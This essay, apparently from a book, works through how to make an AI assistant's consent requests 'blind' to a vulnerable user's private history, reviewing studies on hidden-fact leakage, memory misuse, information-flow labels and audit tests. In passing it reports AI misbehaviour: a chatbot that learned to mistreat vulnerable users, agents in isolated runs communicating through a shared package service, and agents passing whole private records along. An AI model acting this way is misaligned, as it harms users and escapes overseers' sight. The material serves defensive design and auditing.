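A consent request is written in prose, so a fact the model was told to disregard can affect it in more ways than it could affect a yes-or-no answer. Holtzman and West (2026) tested for this kind of leak in *Can You Keep a Secret?* They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked it for a short story. Then they showed a second copy of the model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one was written with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. They used 15 words, from "umbrella" to "justice", and 420 comparisons for each model.

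The stories never used the secret word, but they did include its subject matter. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The second copy picked the right story 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick and 78% for Opus. Five of the seven models scored clearly above chance. In a harder test, Opus named the exact word within 20 guesses for 14 of 30 stories.

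Instructions did help. Without any request for secrecy, four of the five main models scored between 97% and 100%. Telling them to keep the word hidden lowered those scores considerably, but it made no difference for Opus.

A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, failed in a different way. Asked to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man hurling a plate at a wall and driving off at ninety miles an hour. The judges chose the wrong story more often than chance for every model except DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4's stories were so unlike their secret words that the judge was right only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would have given the right answer 91% of the time.

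When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to hide its word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was, unless the word was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead, so the absence of a lighthouse revealed the word.

The same could happen to a request about Joan's bills. An assistant working hard to avoid the subject of grief may become brisk or oddly cheerful, and its tone would depend on her grief. She might find that tone more jarring than a mention of Tom.

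Making models larger doesn't seem to stop the leakage. The small Llama models that Holtzman and West tested showed none, but the 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%. A few results for large models were close to chance. DeepSeek V3.2's judge scored 78% under the milder instruction but 47.5% under the stronger one, which is too near 50% to count as evidence of a leak. GPT-5.4's judge scored 42% under the milder instruction, which still differs from chance, but DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when it did the judging instead.

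### How much room a two-sentence request leaves

Short jokes leaked nothing. They averaged about 12 words, and the judges scored between 46% and 55%. Such short texts leave little room for a leak, but Holtzman and West also found that the models kept telling the same joke. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus wrote that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Five-paragraph essays, which were nearly as long as the stories but had a rigid structure, leaked clearly for only one of the five models tested.

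A fact the model was told to disregard still influences its writing when it has choices about what to say. Longer texts leak more mainly because they contain more of these choices. A two-sentence consent request should leak much less than a story because it only has to state an action, a limit and a way to cancel, which leaves the model fewer choices.

The request still leaves the assistant a few choices of wording. Suppose it may write "pay" or "look after", "bills" or "household worries", and "you can cancel" or "you stay in control". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, so the assistant could sort users into eight groups and send each group a different one. "Look after your household worries" mentions nothing from Joan's life, yet she is the person it would suit best. An experimenter comparing one pair of requests might well miss the pattern, but a company would see it clearly across a million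 requests.

The experiment differs from Joan's case in ways that could make a leak either less or more likely. Holtzman and West used single words in creative writing, and they suggest that more constrained tasks may leak less. They also think that a longer and richer prompt might mask a secret among other influences. But "lighthouse" was irrelevant to the model's goal, whereas Joan's exhaustion bears directly on whether she says yes. They measured whether secrets leak, but not whether the traces influence a reader.

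The jokes do suggest a simple remedy, which is to use a form for the request. If the company writes the sentences once and software fills in the amount and the account, the model doesn't choose any of the wording. The form doesn't settle what to ask for or when, though. Those decisions are more like a story's plot than a joke's punchline, and they would still depend on Joan's history if the assistant made them.

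### Stored memories that turn up in the wrong place

A company could try to show the assistant only the relevant memories instead of telling it to ignore what it remembers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what 18 models do when the prompt contains a person's whole list of saved memories.

In 200 of the test cases, the question concerned one area of life and the list of memories included irrelevant ones from other areas. A model failed a case if another model, acting as judge, found that a memory had improperly influenced at least one of its three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, and it ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. In another 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer and the memories recorded the user's beliefs or self-image. The median failure rate in these cases was about 97%, and even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of them.

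These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers ran an automated search for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. Still, when they randomly swapped memories between the cases about unrelated areas of life, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original, so the particular memories caused most of the failures.

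Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the models only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, the failures on irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0% and those on beliefs from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%. That is a serious problem for a general assistant but matters much less for a consent request, because the request needs only four or five facts and software can supply those directly from a list of permitted fields.

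*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested a gentler method, which kept every memory but sorted the list under headings such as health, finance and family. Across seven models, the best version lowered the failure rate on irrelevant memories by 8.8 points on average, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. The failure rate on beliefs fell only from 96.5% to about 95%.

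Sorting memories by subject would help Joan even less. Her tears over the electricity bill, and the fact that Tom used to pay it, belong under "household finances", so a filter that looks for memories relevant to bills would rank them highest. They are unsuitable because of how the assistant would use them, which a subject heading doesn't record.

### Deleted facts that survive in the replies

Joan could delete the memories herself, if she can find them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, uses the term "internal memory" for stored memories that people can't delete directly through the settings. Even a delete button may remove less than it appears to.

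*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrated the problem in September 2026 with three popular chatbots. ChatGPT mentioned a fact right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot did the same, even though the user had also deleted the fact from its saved memories and Copilot had assured the user that it would not keep it. Gemini lets people delete single messages, but its earlier replies remained and still contained information from the deleted messages.

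People overlook that an assistant's replies can preserve information the user has deleted. Suppose Joan deletes the message in which she wrote that Tom had died. The assistant's answer from that night is still in the history: "I'm so sorry. Shall I set up reminders for the bills he used to handle?" Later replies may draw on that answer, so the fact of Tom's death can still affect the conversation.

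Ohrimenko found that asking a model to forget a fact had little effect. In one test, 100 invented people each told a small OpenAI model ten facts about themselves, then asked it to remove one. Before the request, the models answered questions about that fact correctly every time. Afterwards, GPT-4.1-nano still did so 96% of the time and GPT-5-nano 98.5%. In another test, with longer facts, GPT-5-nano got better at recalling them after the request, perhaps because the request had repeated them.

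The proposed fix is to keep a record of which earlier messages the model saw when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message then also deletes every reply written with that message in view, every reply written with one of those in view, and so on. With this system, accuracy on the deleted facts fell to 2.5%, close to the 1% or 2% that a model with no memory gets by guessing. Deleting messages with similar wording instead worked much worse. To remove as much, it had to delete so many unrelated messages that accuracy on the facts people wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%.

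If the assistant reads the whole conversation before every reply, each reply is recorded as depending on everything before it, so deleting one message also deletes every later reply. Ohrimenko's system avoids this by showing the model only the five most relevant earlier messages. But the system doesn't track links between a person's own messages, so Joan's "he always did the car" would remain after the message about Tom's death was deleted.

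Joan probably doesn't want to delete her messages about Tom. She talks to the assistant about him most nights, and would only want him kept out of one kind of message. Ohrimenko notes that a system can mark messages as unavailable for certain purposes without deleting them, which suits Joan better. For a consent request, though, the company would have to mark nearly everything, so it is simpler to start with nothing and add the permitted fields.

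### Removing an attribute from the activations

The remaining approach, called concept erasure, lets the model read Joan's words and then alters its activations, the internal numbers that probes use. It aims to make one chosen attribute, such as gender, impossible to work out from those numbers while keeping everything else.

The older, linear methods find the direction in which the activations for men and women differ and remove the variation along it. A simple probe that relies on a straight dividing line can then no longer separate the groups, but a more flexible probe can often recover the attribute from curved or scattered patterns that remain.

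Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to defeat flexible probes as well. They train two small networks. An encoder, e, turns the activations x into a shorter code. A decoder, d, receives that code together with the true value of the attribute, c, and tries to rebuild x. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many examples:

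loss = ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · D(e(x), c)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. D measures the statistical dependence between the code and the attribute, and is zero only if the code reveals nothing about the attribute. The weight λ sets how much erasure matters relative to accuracy. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder can leave it out without increasing the error, but everything else has to pass through the code. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero, the code has lost the attribute and nothing more. Their proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the rest of the content.

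In practice the method comes fairly close. One test used short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Before erasure, a probe could identify gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, more than 99% of the time. Erasure reduced this to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Another probe's accuracy at identifying the profession fell from about 80% to 74%, whereas the best earlier method reduced it to 61% at the same level of erasure. More gender information remained in activations from a Llama model, where the probe was right about 63% of the time after erasure.

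Erasure leaves faint traces of the erased information. On two sets of tweets labelled by dialect, a statistical test never detected dependence on dialect in samples of 1,000 erased tweets, but in samples of 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 attempts on one set and 10 of 20 on the other. A company with a million users has far more than 5,000 examples, and if it trains the model on who says yes, the training could pick up the same traces.

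Generating text from erased activations is harder than classifying them. Simai and colleagues tried it with toxicity, replacing the activations at every word with a version rebuilt as non-toxic. Small rebuilding errors accumulated from word to word until the output was unusable. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. A larger code reduced it to 10.9. A milder version, which keeps the original activations and adds a correction, produced fluent text and roughly halved the toxicity. This changes what the model tends to write, but the original activations may still carry the information.

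To erase an attribute, somebody also has to name it and label thousands of examples with it. That is feasible for gender, and it might be worth doing for a few legally protected attributes if the company runs the model itself and can access its activations. But a user model isn't limited to a fixed list of attributes. An engineer who erased "widowed" would still have to deal with Claire, the late nights, the tears over the bill and the offer Joan turned down in the spring, none of which comes with a labelled data set. After Garg's re-analysis of the probes, it is also unclear whether the model holds a definite estimate to remove, even for age or gender.

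## Giving the request to a separate writer that never sees the person

If a separate program that never receives Joan's records writes the consent request, the company doesn't have to make her assistant forget her. The design has four steps.

1. The assistant, which knows Joan, reaches something it can't do without her permission.
2. It fills in a fixed form with spaces for the action, its scope, how long the permission lasts, the risks and the permitted fields. The form is the entire hand-off.
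3. The blind requester turns the form into a message. It may be a template, meaning fixed sentences with blanks, or a fresh instance of a language model that receives only the form.
4. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, shows Joan the message unchanged and records her answer.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, already divides the work in a similar way. A shopping agent, normally a language model, works out what the user wants and fills in a mandate, which records what the agent may buy and how it may pay. A separate "trusted surface", which must not include a language model, shows the user the mandate and obtains consent. If the agent shops while the user is away, the user approves limits in advance. The specification recommends that these limits expire as soon as the task allows.

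AP2 is meant to stop agents from tampering with payments, but it doesn't specify how the agent decides what to put in the mandate. An agent with records of Joan's exhaustion could propose a very broad mandate, and the trusted surface would display it accurately. A blind request therefore needs rules for what the form contains as well as for the screen that displays it.

### The form for Joan's bills

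The UK's Open Banking system, which lets outside companies make payments from people's bank accounts with their consent, has rules for a similar standing permission. Its *VRP Payments under Sweeping Access* (2026) covers sweeping, in which a company moves varying sums between a person's own accounts. The company must show who will receive the money, the most it can take in one payment and in a period such as a month, and when the permission expires. The person can change any of these terms. The bank then displays them again on its own screen, and must reject any payment that breaks them. If the bank uses face recognition, it should wait or ask for a tap before scanning, so that the scan doesn't approve the terms before the person has read them.

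Joan's plain request gave a limit of £300 per bill but no monthly total and no end date, so ten mistaken bills could have cost her £3,000 in a month. A form based on the Open Banking rules would include both.

| Part of the form | Entry for Joan | What decides the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay bills without asking each time | A closed list of actions |
| Payees | Gas, water, council tax | Bills linked to the account |
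| Scope | £300 per bill, £600 per month | The same starting limits for everyone |
| Duration | Six months | The same for everyone |
| Risks | Paying a mistaken bill; low balance | A fixed list for this action |
| Permitted fields | English, large print, account digits, lowest expected balance, late charges, account name needs changing | The list of permitted fields |

The requester doesn't need to see most of the last row. It can write "the account ending ____" and leave the delivery program to insert the digits. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft use the same technique in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their agent can send someone the contents of three emails by passing along the name of the stored result, without the model reading the emails. For Joan's request, the technique hides her exact balance, which could make her nearly unique, from the requester.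 The display software can handle the print size. The requester then needs only her language, the payees and whether to include the sentence about the account name.

With the blanks filled, Joan would read:

> This assistant is asking for permission to pay your gas, water and council tax bills from the account ending 4471 without checking with you each time. It could pay up to £300 per bill and £600 per month, and would notify you after each payment. The permission would end after six months. The assistant could pay a mistaken bill before you notice. Your balance could fall to £35 before the end of the month. You paid £24 in late charges over the past year. This permission does not cover electricity, because the account holder's name needs changing. You can change the limits now or cancel at any time under Settings. If you say no, you will go on getting reminders and paying bills yourself.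 Do you want to give this permission? Yes / No / Ask me another time

A template suits a common request like this one because staff can review every sentence before anyone receives it. But they have to write a template for each action in each language, and an assistant that can do thousands of things will sometimes need a permission that no template covers. A fresh model instance can write that request from the form. It may get the terms wrong, for instance by turning £300 per bill into £300 per month, so the delivery program should check every amount against the form.

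### A definition of blindness

Computer security researchers have had a suitable definition since 1982. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered computers that several groups of people share. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This property is called noninterference. To state it exactly, take any sequence of commands, w, that the users might type, and delete the first group's commands to get a shorter sequence, p(w). Then for every user u in the second group,

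out(w, u) = out(p(w), u),

where out(w, u) is what u sees after the commands in w. Suppose some users can create and edit a file, and their commands don't interfere with Ann. If the file didn't exist at the start, the computer will always report to Ann that there is no such file, whatever the others have done with it.

For a consent request, Joan's records take the place of the first group's commands, and the request takes the place of Ann's screen. Only the permitted fields may make a difference. Because language models choose words partly at random, the definition has to compare probabilities instead of single messages. Let f be the permitted fields, m the rest of the user model, and r a request, including its wording, its timing and what it asks for. The request is blind if

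P(r | f, m) = P(r | f, m′)

for every request r, every f and any two user models m and m′. In words, two people with the same permitted fields must have the same chance of receiving any given request.

Suppose Derek has the same permitted fields as Joan, but his wife is alive and he sleeps well. If a model writes "look after your bills" 30% of the time and "pay your bills" 70% of the time for both of them, the requests are blind, even if Joan gets one phrase and Derek the other. If Joan's chance of "look after" is 60% and Derek's is 30%, the requests are not blind, although neither phrase mentions anything personal. Nobody could tell this from Joan's message alone.

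Goguen and Meseguer meant the definition to cover the manual parts of a system as well as its computers, so an employee who reads Joan's file and then picks the day for her request violates it just as a program would. But they excluded inferences from permitted information. If the permitted fields together suggest a recent death, a request that exploits the suggestion still satisfies the definition. Preventing that requires choosing the fields more carefully or showing the requester fewer of them.

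### Labels that follow the data

Engineers can enforce rules of this kind with information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps it from going anywhere its label doesn't allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how labels combine. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. A program checks the recipient against the label before the system sends the summary.

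Recent designs apply this to AI agents mainly to defeat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The labels record whether data is private and whether it comes from a trusted source. For Joan's assistant, the label on a note about Tom would let the assistant, but not the requester, read the note and anything derived from it.

Language models make such labels hard to use, because they mix everything they read. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities conclude that for now one can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Data soon carries every label and the labels stop being informative, a problem they call "label explosion". Joan's assistant reads her history before it fills in the form, so even an entry of "£300" would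 count as private, and a strict system would block the hand-off.

The usual remedy is a controlled exception, which security engineers call declassification. Costa and colleagues base theirs on how much information an answer can contain. A yes or no can reveal very little, an entry from a closed list can reveal a limited amount, and free text can reveal any amount. A rule can therefore allow the first two and block free text, even when a model that has read private data produces all three. This is the main reason to build the hand-off as a form with closed lists.

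Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their agent because whether to release private information depends so much on the situation. Their agent instead asks the user to approve each action that would release it. That would not work well here, since Joan would have to answer a consent request about what to put in a consent request.

Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive for agents in general, because it would in effect bar an agent that had read anything private from taking any action outsiders could see. They settled for a weaker guarantee, which prevents private data from being copied into an action but still lets an observer learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. The guarantee does not cover timing at all. These gaps are serious for Joan, because a request can exploit her through what it asks for and when it arrives.

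Full noninterference is more practical for consent requests, because software can choose the permission and the timing by rule. Strict limits are also less of a burden on one small program than on the whole assistant. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested an agent that keeps the labels on stored data from one session to the next. The part that plans the agent's work sees descriptions of the stored items but not their contents. The agent completed 29.0% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with the label checks on and 53.0% with them off. Most of the drop came from checks on untrusted data, which many ordinary tasks have to use, so it doesn't measure the effect of protecting privacy alone. It still suggests that few companies would accept such checks on everything Joan's assistant does.

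A company also has to prevent the assistant from giving the requester extra access when starting it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system in which agents act by writing programs, and a checker rejects any program that breaks the stated rules before it runs. An agent can start another agent under tighter rules than its own but never looser ones. This could prevent the requester from opening Joan's files. But the assistant would also write the requester's instructions, so the company would still need the closed form to keep information about Tom out of them.

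### How much the remaining choices can carry

Even with a closed form, each choice left to the assistant can depend on what it has recorded about Joan. The information a choice carries is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits distinguish four cases and three bits distinguish eight, so a choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits. About 20 bits are enough to pick out one person in a million, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million.

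Suppose the company lets the assistant make the following choices. The numbers of options are illustrative, apart from the 24 hours in a day.

| Choice left to the assistant | Options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which permission to seek | 8 | 3.0 bits |
| Spending limit and duration | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Hour of the day | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| How many times to ask | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Which draft to send | 12 | 3.6 bits |
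| All of these together | 276,480 | 18.1 bits |

With a million users, fewer than four people on average would share each combination, so the assistant could treat Joan almost as an individual without writing any of the message.

These are upper limits, and if the assistant made every choice at random, its choices would carry no information about her. But even a small leak may not be safe. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to mistreat a vulnerable 2% of its simulated users, only needed to tell them apart from the rest. Whether a user belongs to that 2% amounts to only about 0.14 bits of information on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Reducing the hours from 24 to 12 would remove one bit and still leave many times what is needed, so the aim should be to remove the assistant's choice altogether.

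### Closing each route

A ten-word free-text box for "reason for request", limited to a vocabulary of a thousand common words, could carry about 100 bits. Agents also tend to put too much in such messages. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran systems of cooperating agents on 1,000 invented scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. They counted a leak whenever a message contained private information the task didn't require. In one workflow, a scheduling agent's appointment confirmation leaked nothing, but the agent had passed the patient's entire medical record to another agent.

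Across nearly 5,000 runs, the messages between agents leaked 68.8% of the time and the final outputs 27.2%. A single agent leaked in 43.2% of its final outputs, so dividing the work did reduce leaks there. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may share less. The result is still a reason not to rely on the assistant to write a discreet summary of Joan's situation.

The company should therefore use closed lists for every entry and have ordinary code reject anything else. Checking the hand-off with another language model would add a second program that can make mistakes. But with closed lists, Joan may miss something nobody put on a list. In England, someone who lives alone can get a quarter off their council tax, and Joan may not have claimed it since Tom died. The assistant might then pay the full bill every month. The form could include a sentence for everyone about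 checking for discounts, but it couldn't tell her that she now probably qualifies.

**Choosing the permission.** If the assistant chooses which permission to request, it could ask a tired person for every permission and a wary one for a single payment. To prevent this, a fixed event should trigger each request, and the company should decide beforehand which permission goes with each event. If Joan tells the assistant to pay the gas bill, it should ask only for permission to make that payment. If she links a bank account, she should get the same request for standing authority as everyone else who links one.

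If each request is narrower, the user has to answer more of them. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks that an agent can't treat as trusted. The user can approve the email once or approve ten actions separately, and their agent decides which to ask for. A company could take that decision away from the assistant by showing every user both options in the same order, but the message would be longer. The company would also have to give up suggestions that come from knowing someone well. Joan might be glad of an offer to handle her insurance renewal, but the assistant couldn't make it unless she raised the subject.

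With a fixed schedule, the request arrives at ten in the morning on the day after anyone links an account. The rule can't be "24 hours later", because Joan probably linked hers after eleven at night and would get the request at the same hour. If a trigger could reveal a person's habits, the delivery program can instead pick a random time between nine and five over the following week. The code that picks the time must not have access to the person's records, and nobody may run it again if the result looks unpromising.

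Both methods will sometimes pick a bad time. A request sent at ten o'clock on Thursday may arrive while Joan is at the hospital about her knees, and a random delay might take her past a bill's due date and cost her another £12 late charge. Requests about a particular bill should therefore go out a fixed number of days before it is due. The request for standing authority can stay open, with no countdown, until she has time to read it.

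Repeated requests can wear people down even if the assistant uses no personal information. If each request had an independent 20% chance of a yes, the chance of at least one yes in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An assistant that chooses whom to keep asking can also target the people most likely to give in. Limiting requests to one every six months for everyone prevents both problems. Joan can still press "Ask me another time" and pick a date, but someone who pressed "No" by mistake would have to find the option in Settings or wait six months.

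**Choosing among drafts.** Even if a requester with no information about Joan writes 12 drafts, the message she receives could still be tailored to her if a program with her profile chooses among them. The scoring model that Hackenburg and colleagues added to their political chatbots did this in some conversations. A single choice among 12 drafts carries at most 3.6 bits of information about the recipient, but the scoring model chose again at each turn, and seven choices could carry 25 bits, more than enough to pick out one person in a million.

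The personal data added little, but selecting among drafts raised the persuasion effect by 2.32 points for the open-source models and slightly lowered the share of accurate claims. For the leading companies' models, it raised the effect by only about 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts were too similar to leave much to choose from. A rigid template would leave nothing to choose from, because all its drafts would be identical.

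If a model writes the request, it should write one draft. If that draft is clumsy or wrong, a checker that sees only the form and the draft can reject it and ask for another. The checker must not score drafts by how many people would agree to the request. Doing so would select the most persuasive message the system could find, even though it would leak nothing about the person, since everyone's drafts would be scored the same way. A company that wants better wording can compare templates openly, choose one and give it to everyone.

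### Outside the form

The assistant talks to Joan most nights, so it could prepare her for the request without altering it. If it wrote "I do worry about you and that electricity bill" on Tuesday evening, the plain message on Wednesday morning would reach someone the assistant had already influenced. Showing the request on a separate screen, as AP2's trusted surface does, stops the assistant from adding a remark beside it, but not from talking to her the night before. The company could forbid the assistant to bring up bill payments unprompted until she has answered. But the company would again be relying on an instruction, and if Joan herself asks what to do about the bills, refusing to discuss them would be unkind and might cost her money.

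The programs may also be able to communicate through shared software that nobody thought of as a way to do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. Agents in runs that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. Joan's assistant isn't trying to communicate with the requester, but the two might use the same memory store, or the same account, whose settings add saved memories to every prompt. The simplest protection is to run the requester under an account that has never belonged to any user. Its logs should go somewhere the assistant can't read, because the assistant could later use a record of which wording Joan accepted.

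## Testing whether a request was blind

If the company tells an auditor that its consent requests are blind, the auditor can't confirm this from Joan's message alone and has to compare it with requests to other people who have the same permitted fields.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the auditor keeps the action and the permitted fields the same, changes the person, and checks whether anyone can tell the resulting requests apart. Derek can stand in for Joan because he also needs large print, his balance also falls to £35 before the end of the month, and his electricity account also needs a new name, since he has just taken over the house from his brother. He differs from Joan in that his wife is alive and he sleeps well. If his account didn't need a new name, a reader could identify Joan's request by the sentence about the name change, which she is supposed to receive.

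1. The auditor copies both records into test accounts and has the whole system produce a request for each, starting afresh every time.
2. A reader, who may be a person or a language model, sees both records and one request written for each person, and says which request was Joan's.
3. Joan's request comes first in half of the trials, because some readers favour one position. Several models that served as readers in the secret-word experiment did so strongly.
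4. The auditor counts the correct answers. If the requests contain no clue, the reader will be right about half the time.

With a fixed template, software can compare the two requests character by character, and any difference is a leak. If a language model writes the requests, its wording varies from one run to the next, so the auditor has to compare many of them statistically.

A classifier can replace the reader. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the method for any two collections of data. The auditor labels each request "Joan" or "Derek", shuffles them, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the two collections come from the same source, the classifier's accuracy on the unseen requests should stay near 50%. The auditor doesn't have to guess in advance how the requests might differ. However, the requests used for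 training can't also count as trials, and a simple classifier may miss a complicated pattern.

### How many trials it takes

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the chance of detecting a real difference. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detection. Under those standards, if the reader's true accuracy is a, the number of trials n is roughly

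√n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5).

For a reader who is right 55% of the time, this gives √n = (0.98 + 0.42) / 0.05 = 28, or about 780 trials.

| Reader's true accuracy | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 66% | 75 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Each trial needs a new pair of requests, because showing a reader the same two messages 780 times would measure only how consistent the reader is.

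Passing a test of this size shows that a reader probably can't reach 55%, but smaller leaks can get through. Suppose the system tailors its requests to a vulnerable 2% of users and treats everyone else alike. A perfect reader would be right every time for the 2% and half the time for the rest, so its accuracy would be

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

If a system singles out recently widowed people, 780 trials with people chosen at random would catch it less than one time in ten. For an auditor who suspects this, testing them separately takes far fewer trials. A reader who gets six out of six right is unlikely to be guessing, since a guesser would get all six right or all six wrong only about 3% of the time.

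### Why a score below 50% is also a leak

In 780 trials, a reader who is guessing will nearly always score between 46.5% and 53.5%. A score of 42% is as suspicious as one of 58%, because a reader is unlikely to be wrong that often unless the requests differ. For example, if a requester avoiding the subject of grief became brisk with Joan, a reader who expected the message to Joan to be gentle would keep choosing Derek's instead.

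Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. When Holtzman and West broke down GPT-5.4's 42% score by secret word, they found it was right every time for "entropy", 86% of the time for "justice", 4% for "copper" and never for "bracket". A slightly different list of words could have produced an average of exactly 50%. An auditor should therefore report a score for each pair of people as well as the overall score.

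### Weak and strong readers

A result near 50% may mean only that the reader was not good enough. The weakest check is a search for names, addresses and other identifiers. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a language model could guess writers' attributes from Reddit-style posts before and after commercial software masked such details. Overall accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. It fell from 59% to 10% for where people lived, but only from 89% to 79% for gender, and it did not fall for income. Similarly, a request containing none of Joan's details could still be recognizably written for her.

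A language model reading the full text does better, and a more capable model can find more. In the secret-word experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 matched its own stories to their secrets 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the same stories 87% of the time.

Training a reader on the system under audit can make a larger difference. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) showed this with stored memories in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They put a random selection of one user's memories into Claude Opus 4.6's context, gave it routine tasks, and tested whether a reader could tell from its replies which memories it had been given. A general-purpose model instructed to look for explicit mentions identified 8.2% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were absent. A small model trained on Opus's replies identified 63.8% of the memories that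 were present, including some that the reply never discussed, but wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent.

If each memory were present half the time, the general reader would be right 53% of the time and the trained one 66%. By the table above, an auditor would need about 2,200 trials with the general reader and 75 with the trained one. The trained reader makes too many mistakes to prove that any single reply was tailored, but an auditor looks for a pattern across many replies. The experiment covered only one user's profile and one model, so the gap may differ for other users or models. Fairoze and colleagues also note that a message's length and formatting can carry information, so a reader should see the message as Joan would, including its layout.

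Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, used a matching test on a system that resembles an assistant editing a blind draft. A large model writes an answer without seeing the user's profile, and a small model on the user's device changes some of the words to suit the user. GPT-4.2 then tried to match each question to one of five profiles. It was right 22.5% of the time from the question alone and 24% with the edited answer as well, compared with 20% for random guessing. In a related test of guessing a personal attribute, the scores were 55% and 58.5%.

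Salemi and Zamani conclude that the edits leak very little. But each test used only 200 examples, so the rise from 22.5% to 24% is a difference of three examples, and the true matching rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 30%. The other four profiles also had to resemble the real one for the test to work. When the researchers picked them at random, GPT-4.2 found the right person nearly every time from the question alone. An auditor would have the same problem if they compared Joan with a 22-year-old student whose permitted fields differ from hers.

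### Finding which fact made the difference

If a reader can tell Joan's requests from Derek's, the company will want to know which part of her records caused the difference. *ConMem* (2026), a method for testing memory systems, produces one answer with a particular memory and one without it. A language model then judges whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. For a blind request, even a useful change is a leak. The language model can also miss differences that a trained reader would find.

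The auditor should vary how each fact appears in the records. Joan's records could contain a stored note that reads "widowed", or only her remark that "he always did the car". Tonneau and colleagues calculated how often an audit that relied on one such signal would misidentify the group a model favoured, judged by the majority of signals. The error rates were 32.4% for race and 22.6% for gender. They recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each one.

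Measuring features of the wording can help explain a difference that a classifier finds. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) audits persuasive messages that models write for people of different ages and genders. It measures vocabulary, style and persuasive framing, which includes how certain a message sounds and how strongly it directs the reader to act. If Joan's requests were more directive than Derek's, the company would know what to look for in its instructions.

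### Timing, frequency and choice of request

Testing only the wording would miss a standard message the system sent on one of Joan's bad nights. Security researchers have a similar problem with programs that leak secrets through their running time. *NIFuzz* (2025) describes a password checker that compares a guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It gives the same answer to every wrong guess, but takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who times it can work out the password character by character.

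The auditor therefore needs logs from the whole system. For each request, they should record the event that triggered it, the permission requested, every entry in the form, the time it went out, the number of earlier requests and the number of drafts. If the company uses fixed rules, the auditor can work out from the trigger what should have happened and spot a mismatch without statistics. For example, if Joan linked her bank account on Monday, the log should show the standard request at ten on Tuesday.

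If the delivery program picks a random time, the auditor has to compare many requests. *FreeSBee* (2026), a study of encryption software, compares the running times for one fixed input with those for many random inputs. It uses a statistic called t, the difference between the two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. A value above 4.5 counts as evidence that the input affects the timing. The study repeats the test with other fixed inputs because some reveal a leak sooner than others. An auditor could similarly compare the delays for Joan's record with the delays for randomly chosen records, then do the same for Derek's.

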